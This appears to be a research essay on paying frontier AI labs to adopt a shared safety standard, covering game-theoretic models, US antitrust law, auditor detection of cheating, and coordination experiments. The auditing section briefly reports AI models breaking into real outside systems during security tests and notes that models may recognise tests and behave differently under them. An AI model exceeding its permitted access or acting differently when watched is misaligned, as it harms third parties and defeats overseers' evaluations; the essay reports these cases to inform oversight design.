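With moderate discounts, which lab to subsidize depends on details that a payer is unlikely to know. Jensen and colleagues consider two labs, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and let the payer halve the price for either. If any lab can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is safer to help the weaker lab, which would cut corners on safety if it fell further behind. If θ is higher, it is safer to help the stronger lab, because a larger lead lets it spend more on safety. If θ is higher still, the safest policy is to help neither. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger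 lab is safer than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1.

Which lab the payer should support depends on why one lab is more careful than the other. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the labs disagree enough about how hard safety is to achieve, the payer should help the one that thinks it is harder. But if one lab is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to help its less careful rival. The rival can cut fewer corners once it is ahead, and the careful lab won't cut many even when it is behind.

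Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and checked these claims on a finite set of cases, so the claims are not theorems. The model also lets labs use discounted compute however they like. A discount that a lab gets only if it commits to a level of safety is of most interest here, but the researchers leave that to future work.

Their formulas do show how to write such a condition. Suppose a lab uses 20 units of compute for safety and 80 for performance, with α and β at 1/2 and θ at 2. A provider gives it 20 more units for safety use only. If the lab keeps using 20 of its own units for safety, its safety odds rise by 41%. But if it moves those 20 units to performance, which the terms allow, it has 20 for safety and 100 for performance, and its safety odds fall by 20%. The provider should therefore set a minimum for the lab's total safety compute, which in this case is 40 units.

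A fixed minimum for safety compute would become too weak as a lab's models improved, so the minimum needs to rise as the lab grows. To stay equally safe while increasing its performance compute from 80 to 100, this lab would have to increase its safety compute from 20 to about 31.

### Subsidies that replace private spending

A subsidy can also fail because someone else cuts spending in response. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. Both the lab and the businesses can train the model to be safer. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer, while the lab benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

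The lab tends to invest too little because it bargains over its fees and so receives only part of the gain. Suppose customers pay by subscription, both sides have equal bargaining power, and the effect of the lab's training data on a business's own task grows with the square root of the amount of data. If the businesses also do some training, the lab collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

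A subsidy covering half the lab's costs would close this gap. But it would not make the chatbots safer, because the businesses would cut their own training by just enough to cancel the improvement. To increase safety in this situation, the payer would have to subsidise the businesses. Subsidising the lab increases safety only when the lab already does so much training that the businesses do none.

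Fines for accidents increase safety without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Liability protection raises profits and may speed adoption, but it reduces safety. In one version of Tsoy's formula, halving the part of accident costs that training can prevent lowers the businesses' target for safety training by 29%. A government that offers adopters protection from lawsuits therefore needs a standard strict enough to make up for the caution that this protection removes.

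Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes regulators can enforce the rules perfectly, so the exact results don't apply to frontier safety standards. But labs could respond to subsidies similarly. If a government paid for a shared set of safety tests, each lab might drop some of its own. The government would need to know what testing the labs were already doing before it could tell how much its money had added.

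### How much money is at stake?

Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Public money for AI safety is small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The body that became the UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, less than a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. In the same year, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years to give researchers access to computing power and data, which is about two weeks of that revenue. Proposed fines can be small too. The civil penalty of $1 million per violation in a draft federal AI bill, reported in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

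A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost. An imaginary lab has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, growing by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did, so its revenue next quarter would be about $25 billion. If a safety rule delayed all of that growth by four weeks, revenue would be $22.2 billion, a loss of about $2.8 billion. If only half of the growth depends on new models, the loss would be about $1.4 billion.

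That cost assumes the lab's rivals wait too. If the lab waits alone and 3% of its customers switch to a rival for a year, it loses another $2 billion in revenue. Both the half and the 3% are guesses, and the lab would lose less profit than revenue because it would also spend less on serving customers. Even so, a safety institute probably couldn't cover such a delay from its budget, though it could pay for shared tests and auditors, which cost far less.

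Compute providers can offer more. If all of Anthropic's commitments were for computing, a 1% discount on them would be worth about $9 billion, several times the cost of the hypothetical delay.

No government or company appears to give frontier labs money or compute for keeping to a shared safety standard. The nearest examples fund research. The UK's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offers grants and cloud computing to people working on AI safety, but it does not require labs to change how they build or release models.

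### Payers with interests of their own

Cloud companies already give individual labs special terms. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), which argues that these partnerships are unlikely to break antitrust law, reports that the cloud company typically gets shares in the lab, part of the lab's revenue and a commitment to use its cloud. Adding a safety condition to such a contract would be legally simpler than setting up a public subsidy.

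A provider that owns part of a lab may pay for a standard out of self-interest. In the four-lab example, A is 14 better off when the standard holds than when it collapses. A provider that owned half of A would gain 7, so it could pay D the 6 that D needs and still gain 1.

But the same provider would want the standard to suit A. Google's position is particularly complicated because it sells compute to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it through Gemini. A lab in D's position would have good reason to refuse a discount that let a rival's owner inspect its work. An independent auditor could do the inspection instead, but the provider would still control the price.

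Compute providers make more money when labs train more, so they are more likely to pay for a standard that requires testing, which costs them little, than for one that slows training. The same applies to chip companies such as Nvidia.

The cost of a discount to the provider depends on how busy its data centres are. If it has spare capacity, compute worth 6 to D may cost the provider much less. If compute is scarce, the provider loses a sale to another customer for every hour it gives D. Cutting D off would cost the provider even more if D were one of its largest customers, and D would know this. A discount for adopting the standard is therefore easier to believe than a threat to stop supplying a lab that leaves it.

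A government can make stronger threats, at least to companies in its own country. The US recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). But the US government can't fine a Chinese lab for ignoring a US standard, and Congress is very unlikely to vote to pay a Chinese lab to comply.

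The fear that US labs would lose their lead in a slowdown has some basis. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include most large US labs, testified that the lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A four-week pause in development would use up roughly a fifth of the remaining lead.

A delay in release might have the opposite effect. Meserole attributed part of the narrowing to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If US labs first released their best models only to trusted partners, Chinese labs would have to wait longer to copy them. But as Just Security points out, access to any one of several comparable models could be enough for distillation, so the plan works only if every leading US lab takes part. This is an extreme form of complementarity, because restraint by three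 labs out of four would achieve almost nothing. A payer that wanted such a delay would have to include D.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between rivals to limit output are the standard example. A joint pause in AI development could fall into this category, argues Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

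A court may not accept safety as a defence even if it looks at the reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state governments.

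The risk depends on the design. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact between labs carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor falls in between, because one lab's failed test can still stop another's work. Felstead also points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

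A payer could copy the middle design by contracting with each lab separately. However, the cheapest offers described earlier, the guarantee and the pledge, depend on what a lab's rivals do, and a court might see such terms as evidence of an agreement among the labs. Ranked flat payments have no terms about rivals and would probably be safer under antitrust law, but they cost 36 instead of 6.

Payments from one lab to another look even riskier. If A, B and C each paid 2 to D to follow a rule that delayed its models, they would be paying a competitor to hold back a product. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company's payment to a rival to delay a competing drug can violate antitrust law. So the result that the four labs need no outside money may have little practical use in the US unless the law changes.

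Labs already face such claims. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Fear of liability also discourages much milder cooperation. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

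Felstead notes that most of the problem would disappear if Congress required labs to stop development at certain danger thresholds, because labs would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. A regulator with the power to require this would also have much less need for subsidies.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower solution on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims. Companies could share information or assist each other in dealing with listed AI security risks, which include help with building weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they notified the Justice Department first.

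The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their plan was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill doesn't mention cash payments. It defines assistance to include software, hardware, data, staff and "other resources", so it might protect a company that lent a rival compute for safety testing. But the recipient must use the assistance for a security purpose and have controls to limit other uses. Money paid to D for lost profit, which it could spend as it liked, would probably not qualify. The bill is less clear about whether compensation could be part of an agreement to delay a model. It would more likely protect a payer that provided testing equipment or staff.

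*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's endorsers. Just Security's article makes the fullest case for the bill. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. They argue that guidance from federal agencies would help but would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. They cite a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress passed because similar guidance had left too much doubt.

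The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

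Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

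That guidance does not seem to exist yet. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*.

A state government might be able to act sooner. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. For this, courts generally require a state to set out a clear policy and actively supervise the companies that follow it. A state that paid labs to adopt a standard would already want to check that they were complying, and the same inspectors might also be able to provide the supervision that courts require.

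## What if adoption costs are private and compliance is hard to see?

The payment of 6 that keeps lab D on the standard is right only if the payer knows that D's adoption cost is 36 and can see whether D has adopted. Every other minimum so far depends on the same two assumptions. In practice, D knows its own cost much better than the payer does, so it can exaggerate that cost. It can also take the money and quietly carry on as before.

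### Labs that overstate their costs

Suppose the payer promises to cover each lab's shortfall, which is its adoption cost minus the 30 it gains from the other three, and relies on each lab to report its own cost. D can report 40 and collect 10. A can report 36 and collect 6, although its true cost is 16 and it would have stayed without a subsidy. Economists call this extra money an information rent, because a lab gets it only when the payer doesn't know how little the lab would accept.

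If the payer knows only that no lab's cost is above 36, all four labs will claim 36. The total subsidy is then 24, the same as for the equal grants described earlier, so the payer might as well offer those without asking about costs. If the payer knows only that no cost is above 40, each lab gets 10 and the total is 40. Guarantees that depend on how many labs adopt have the same weakness, since the payer also calculates them from the labs' costs.

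The payer can offer less than the worst case requires, but then it may lose D. Suppose D's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50, the other three labs need nothing, and the standard is worth 24 to the payer. Offering D 20 guarantees that it stays and leaves the payer 4 ahead. If the payer offers 12 instead, D accepts 60% of the time and the payer is then 12 ahead, for an average gain of 7.2. In the other 40% of cases the standard collapses, even though it was worth more to the payer than D's shortfall.

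According to Novikov, Western mechanism design usually averages over the likely costs, while the Russian theory of active systems plans for the worst case. Planning for the worst case suits a payer that would regret a collapse much more than an overpayment.

Auctions are a common way to find out what suppliers will accept, but they work only if some bidders can lose, which rules them out for a payer that needs all four labs. Suppose it needs only three. With three adopters, each gains 20 from the other two, so B would join for nothing, C for 4 and D for 16, while A would pay up to 4 to join. In one common auction format, the three lowest bidders win and each receives the lowest losing bid. Each lab then does best to bid honestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. But D's losing bid sets the price at 16, so the payer spends 48 on A, B and C, which it could have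 recruited for 4 if it had known their costs. A price ceiling of 6 would cut the total to 18, but if the payer guessed too low and set the ceiling below 4, it would lose C.

Under some payment rules, each lab does best by reporting its true adoption cost, even when the payer needs every lab to join. The best known, the Groves mechanism, pays each lab what its participation is worth to everyone else. If the standard is worth 20 to the payer, D's participation is worth 50, because without D the payer would lose 20 and the other three labs would lose a total of 30. Likewise, A gets 30, B gets 34 and C gets 38. The payer would spend 152 on something worth 20 to it, because the rule pays each lab as if everything depended on that lab.

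Checking the costs would be cheaper, where possible. An auditor can look at invoices for testing, but much of D's cost may be sales it would lose by releasing a model later, which no invoice records.

### Keeping each lab unsure of its place

Even a payer that knows the costs might save money by hiding its offers. The divide-and-conquer scheme pays the first lab most because that lab can't count on anyone else. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, ask what happens if nobody knows who is first.

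The analysis uses Winter's team model. In a two-worker version of the earlier example, a worker needs a reward of 4 to make the effort if the other is idle, and 2 if the other works. The cheapest public contracts that make effort by both workers the only equilibrium offer 4 to one and 2 to the other, for a total of 6. A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to be working or idle needs only 2.67, which is less than the average of 4 and 2. If the payer could keep both workers this uncertain, the total would be 5.33.

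The payer can get close with a lottery. It picks a random number from 1 to 10, gives that number to one worker chosen at random, and gives the other worker the next number up. Each worker sees only their own number.

- A worker with number 1 must hold the lower number. It gets 4 and works whatever the other does.
- A worker with number 2 faces either a 1, who will certainly work, or a 3, who may not. The two are equally likely, so 2.67 is enough.
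- Number 2 is now reliable, so a worker with number 3 is in the same position, and the argument continues up to number 10.
- A worker with number 11 knows that the other has number 10 and will work, so 2 is enough.

The average bill is 5.4, and it falls towards 5.33 as the range of numbers grows. The two workers also usually get equal pay.

For labs that receive flat payments, the saving mostly disappears. In the team model, doubt saves money because, as a worker becomes more confident, the required reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The flat payment a lab needs is its cost minus its expected gain from fellow adopters, so it falls at a constant rate as the lab expects more of them. If each of the four labs thinks it is equally likely to be first, second, third or fourth, it needs the same payment as in Heijmans's scheme, and the total is 36, the same as with public ranked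 payments. If all four labs have a cost of 20, secrecy still cuts the total from 30 to 20.

Offers to a handful of frontier labs probably wouldn't stay secret. Halac and colleagues show that if players can prove to one another what they were offered, secret offers do no better than public ones. They suggest this may be why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay. Labs designing a standards body together already talk to one another, and a public payer would probably have to publish its grants. A cloud company could write confidentiality into its contracts, but that wouldn't reduce the total it pays the four labs in the example.

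### Labs that cheat

A lab that claims to follow the standard but secretly keeps its own practice gets its own-practice payoff, c, which is the adoption cost it has avoided. If nobody notices, it also keeps the 30 it gains from the other three and its subsidy, s. If an auditor catches it, which happens with probability q, it loses both. So an honest lab gets 30 + s, while a cheat can expect

c + (1 − q)(30 + s)

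Honesty is at least as good when q(30 + s) ≥ c, which means that the subsidy must be at least

s = c/q − 30

or zero if that is negative.

| Chance of detection (q) | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 30 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 42 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

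When the payer catches 50% of cheats, even A needs a subsidy to stay honest, although it gains more from the standard than any other lab. At a 40% detection rate, the subsidies equal everything the four labs earn from full adoption. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% saves almost 29 in subsidies, so the payer should improve auditing rather than pay more if the improvement costs less than that. Raising it from 90% to 100% saves only 4. The ranked payments that start the standard from nothing also rise as detection gets worse, from 36 at 100% to 132 at 50%.

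False alarms weaken the incentive to comply as much as missed cheats do. If the auditor fails 10% of honest labs, and those labs lose the gain and the subsidy as caught cheats do, q in the formula becomes q minus 0.1. An auditor that catches 90% of cheats is then no better than one that catches 80% and never fails an honest lab.

Deposits can replace most of the extra subsidy. Suppose the chance of catching a cheater is 0.5 and each lab puts up a deposit of 36, which it forfeits if caught. D still needs a subsidy of 6 to join, which brings its payoff from complying to 36. If it cheats, it gets 36 from its own practice, plus a 50% chance of keeping another 36 and a 50% chance of losing its deposit. Its expected payoff is also 36, so it gains nothing by cheating. The total subsidy is back to 6. Labs would be reluctant to risk such a deposit if false alarms were common.

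### What outsiders can see

METR, a group that evaluates AI models and companies, published several reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026. They are useful evidence of how much an outsider can find out, although none of them tested compliance with a shared standard.

The October review was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the company that the risk was low, but were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. This gives a payer reason to think q may be small when the auditor sees only what the lab has written about itself.

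Paper reviews can still catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but only because of other evidence.

The November work was much more thorough. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training compute and internal models' test scores, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). With that access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's July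 models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

This work took about half a year of one person's time, which costs very little compared with any subsidy that would interest a frontier lab. But a payer can't easily stop a payment just because a lab has "plausibly" broken a rule, so the standard needs thresholds that an auditor can say a lab has either met or missed.

The payer also has to learn what the auditor finds. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence was missing. A payer could accept redactions like these, because it needs a verdict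 more than the evidence. A veto is much worse. If an auditor catches 90% of cheats but a third of its findings never reach the payer, the chance of detection falls to 0.6, and the four labs need 43 instead of 10.

METR may not be independent enough for this job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator's authority. A payer could supply some of the missing authority by making access a condition of payment. A lab that shut out its auditor would then lose the money, just as if the auditor had caught it cheating.

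Even a lab that wants to find its own breaches can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. While gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained the fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside review helped uncover the fourth case, but the auditor still depended on the lab to know which records existed.

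An auditor can confirm that a lab ran a test or reported an incident on time, but confirming that it has no secret training run is much harder. Hidden capability made pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tests of the models also have limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case their behaviour under test may not be typical.

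So the payer should consider how likely cheating is to be caught under each rule. Suppose D's costs are 12 for rules that an auditor can always check and 24 for a rule where cheating is caught half the time. D then needs a subsidy of 18 to stay honest. If the payer drops the hard-to-check rule, D needs no subsidy, but this may be bad for the public, since that rule could be the one that matters most.

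### Pressure for a weaker standard

The payer and the labs can both save money by weakening the standard. Suppose the members rewrite it so that every lab's cost falls by a sixth. With detection at 0.5, the subsidy bill drops from 72 to 43, the same drop as if the payer had raised detection to 0.6. If the payer kept its subsidies unchanged, the four labs would gain 16 in total, and each would have a reason to vote for the change. The public would bear the loss, but it has no vote in a body run by its members. The payer could guard against this with a contract that ties the subsidy to compliance with a named version of the standard and allows a cut if the members weaken it.

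D can also threaten to leave unless it gets more money. The threat is believable because a subsidy of exactly 6 leaves D no better off inside the standard than outside. If the standard collapsed, the other three labs would lose 30 between them and the payer would lose whatever the standard was worth to it, so D could ask for far more than 6. The same threat from A would be much weaker because A would lose 14 by leaving.

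A weak rule can leave a product less safe than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which a developer builds a general model and a specialist adapts it for one use. Each can add safety, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount it adds. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company, and neither can evade it.

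In the simplest case, where revenue equals the level of safety and the companies split it equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.4. The developer can stop adding safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the specialist alone will reduce the product's safety however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some.

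Minimums on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company already wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

The developer in this model is closest to a frontier lab, and the backfiring comes from a rule that exempts the developer. A standard for frontier labs would set a minimum for the developer, and the model gives no reason to expect that to reduce safety. The model has no rival developers, so it can't show whether a weak shared standard would lead careful labs to relax their precautions. That could happen if customers treated every certified lab as equally safe, because a lab would get no credit for exceeding the minimum.

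### When the labs expect to deal with each other again

The detection table treats cheating as a single decision, but a lab that is caught this year may also lose its place in the standard in later years. Suppose a lab values each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's, and a caught lab has to live on its own practice for good. The minimum subsidy is then

s = c((1 − d)/q + d) − 30

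or zero if that is negative. With detection at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the total falls from 72 to 9.6, and only D needs a payment. At d = 0.5 the total is 30. If labs care enough about the future, reputation can do most of the work of a better auditor.

Frontier labs are probably not that patient. A lab that expects the race to be decided within a year or two gains little from a good reputation in year five, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before. The lab may also doubt that the others would carry out the punishment. In the four-lab example, the standard fails if any member is gone, so D knows that A, B and C would hurt themselves by expelling it. The threat of forfeiting a deposit is more credible, because the others can take D's money and still keep D as a member.

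## Have payments moved groups onto a shared standard before?

The evidence on such payments comes from outside AI. Experimenters have paid groups of students to coordinate, and governments have paid countries and hospitals. In the laboratory, payments have often worked even when they were too small to guarantee success. The two public programmes combined payments with penalties, so their results are harder to interpret.

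### Groups stuck at the bottom

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied how to get a group out of a bad equilibrium. This is closer to the payer's problem than whether players would choose to be careful, which the AI race experiments described earlier tested. Groups of four students played the employees of a firm for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. Each hour cost the employee 5 units. The firm then paid everyone a bonus for each hour worked by the group's least hard-working member. Economists call this a weak-link game, an extreme form of complementarity.

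At the starting bonus of 6, it is an equilibrium for all four employees to work 40 hours, which gives each of them 240, compared with 200 if nobody works. But an employee who moves from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 if any colleague stays at 0 and gains only 10 if all three follow, so the move is worthwhile only if the employee is about 94% sure that each colleague will follow. The experimenters intended most groups to collapse, and after ten rounds 45 of the 58 groups had at least one member working zero hours.

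For the next ten rounds, most groups got a bonus of 8, 10 or 14. In theory, none of these rules out the bad equilibrium, because the bonus still pays nothing if one member does no work. Even at 14, an employee who goes first has to be 71% sure that each colleague will work too. The table covers the 38 groups that had been stuck at zero before their bonus rose.

| New bonus | Stuck groups | Groups with all four at 40 hours after ten rounds |
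|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 14 | 24 | 7 |

Eleven of the 38 groups still had a member at zero, and another twelve ended up in between. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve, so the break between rounds can't explain the recoveries.

The largest bonus did no better than the smaller ones, and possibly worse, though it cost much more. If everyone works 40 hours, raising the bonus from 6 to 14 costs the payer 1,280 units a round, compared with 320 for raising it to 8. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal. Nearly everyone raised their effort at once, whatever the size of the bonus increase, and groups did best when several members raised theirs sharply. Groups that spent twenty rounds at the low bonus before an increase recovered somewhat less well, though the evidence for this is weak.

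The experimenters also cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 for the last ten rounds in ten groups. Eight of these groups were above zero at the time. Four of them kept their level or returned to it, and four ended lower. A cut from 14 to 10 did no harm on average. In the version they published in 2006, Brandts and Cooper write that later cuts had "little effect on behavior", which understates the effect of the larger cut.

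The experiment gives some support for paying more to start a standard than to maintain it. But full effort was already an equilibrium at the experiment's original bonus, whereas the four labs would still need the subsidy of 6 for D. The students also had identical payoffs, played for about $25 each, and saw all four effort levels after every round. Labs have billions at stake and may wait months to learn whether a rival has complied.

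### Messages and money

Groups recover less often when members see only the lowest effort in the group. Brandts and Cooper (2005) used this harder version in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, where another student acted as manager and set the bonus from the eleventh round on. Some managers could also send written messages to their employees, and in some groups the employees could write back.

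| Messages allowed | Groups | Average bonus | Average lowest effort (hours) | Manager's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 183 |
| Manager to employees | 27 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 376 |
| Both ways | 21 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 446 |

With almost the same bonus, two-way messages raised the lowest effort nearly fivefold. Groups in Cleveland did much better than groups in Barcelona, and the experimenters didn't balance the groups between the two cities, but the order of the three rows is the same in both.

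The most effective managers asked for a specific number of hours, pointed out that everyone would gain, and told employees that the bonus was good, though it didn't have to be especially good. Messages asking for more effort were associated with a 33% rise in the manager's profit, while raising the bonus by one unit slightly reduced profit. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison in the table, because managers chose what to write.

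The experiment suggests that a clear public request might save much of the extra 30 needed to start the standard in the four-lab example. A regulator could ask every lab to adopt a named version of the standard on a set date. The regulator would still have to pay lab D, because D does not gain from the shared standard, whereas the students all stood to gain from the outcome their manager asked for.

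### Equal and unequal pay

Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested divide-and-conquer payments on teams of three students in identical roles. Each student chose whether to work, at a cost of 90. The team produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when zero, one, two or three students worked, so each additional worker added more than the last.

A student who expected both teammates to shirk needed at least 4.5 per unit to make working worthwhile. This fell to 3.6 if one teammate worked and about 2.6 if both did. In some teams, the three students received 5, 4 and 3 per unit, which made full effort the only equilibrium. In others, the same total was split equally, at 4 each. Since 4 was too little for anyone to work alone, everyone shirking was also an equilibrium.

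Over six rounds, students with unequal pay worked 92% of the time and students with equal pay 72%. The worst-paid students worked 89% of the time, so resentment did little to reduce effort. The experimenters then kept the unequal pay but changed the technology so that each extra worker added less than the one before. Effort fell to 65%, and the worst-paid students worked only 22% of the time. The theory also predicts this, since the third student now gains by shirking when the other two work. A payer that ranks labs without checking for complementarity could get a similar drop in effort.

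The comparison between equal and unequal pay rests on only 23 teams, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The teams with equal pay did worse than those with unequal pay, even though full effort was already risk dominant for them. This conflicts with the earlier result from Heijmans and Suetens, in which risk-dominance subsidies did better than divide-and-conquer ones.

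One possible explanation is how far the payments exceeded the minimum. The cheapest ranked rates for these teams would total about 10.7 per unit, and Goerg and colleagues paid 12, so every student had a clear reason to work. Heijmans and Suetens compared schemes that paid only the minimum. In a ranked scheme of this kind, each player gains almost nothing by following the plan, so a small doubt about whether the first player will follow it can stop the rest. If this explanation is right, a payer should add a margin to every payment in the ranking.

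### Paying only some of the players

Two other experiments tested whether paying a few players leads the rest to join. In one, Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011, *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*) had 48 groups of six play a game in which each player could buy protection against losses. Protection cost 32 per round and worked better when more of the group bought it. In the subsidised groups, two players paid only 10, which made buying protection their best choice whatever the others did.

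In theory, the subsidy was too small to guarantee full protection. It guaranteed only two buyers, and each of the other four players needed at least four others to buy before protection paid off. A ranked scheme that made full protection the only equilibrium would have cost about 54 per round, compared with 44 for this one. Even so, the subsidised groups usually coordinated better and earned more in total.

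The subsidy ended after twenty rounds. When losses were random, most groups kept protection high afterward. When each student lost a fixed amount equal to the average loss, protection declined. Gong and colleagues suggest that with fixed losses, the subsidy had crowded out students' other reasons for coordinating. AI accidents are more like the random losses, which is mildly encouraging. But the students could suffer a loss in any round and learn from it, while a lab may never experience the disaster that a standard is meant to prevent.

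Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, compared two subsidies in a similar seven-player game. One halved the price of protection for everyone. The other gave two players free protection, simulated in the game's rules rather than given to real participants. Halving the price raised the share of people buying protection by about 26 percentage points. Free protection for two players raised the share among the other five by only 6 to 9 points, an increase that was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

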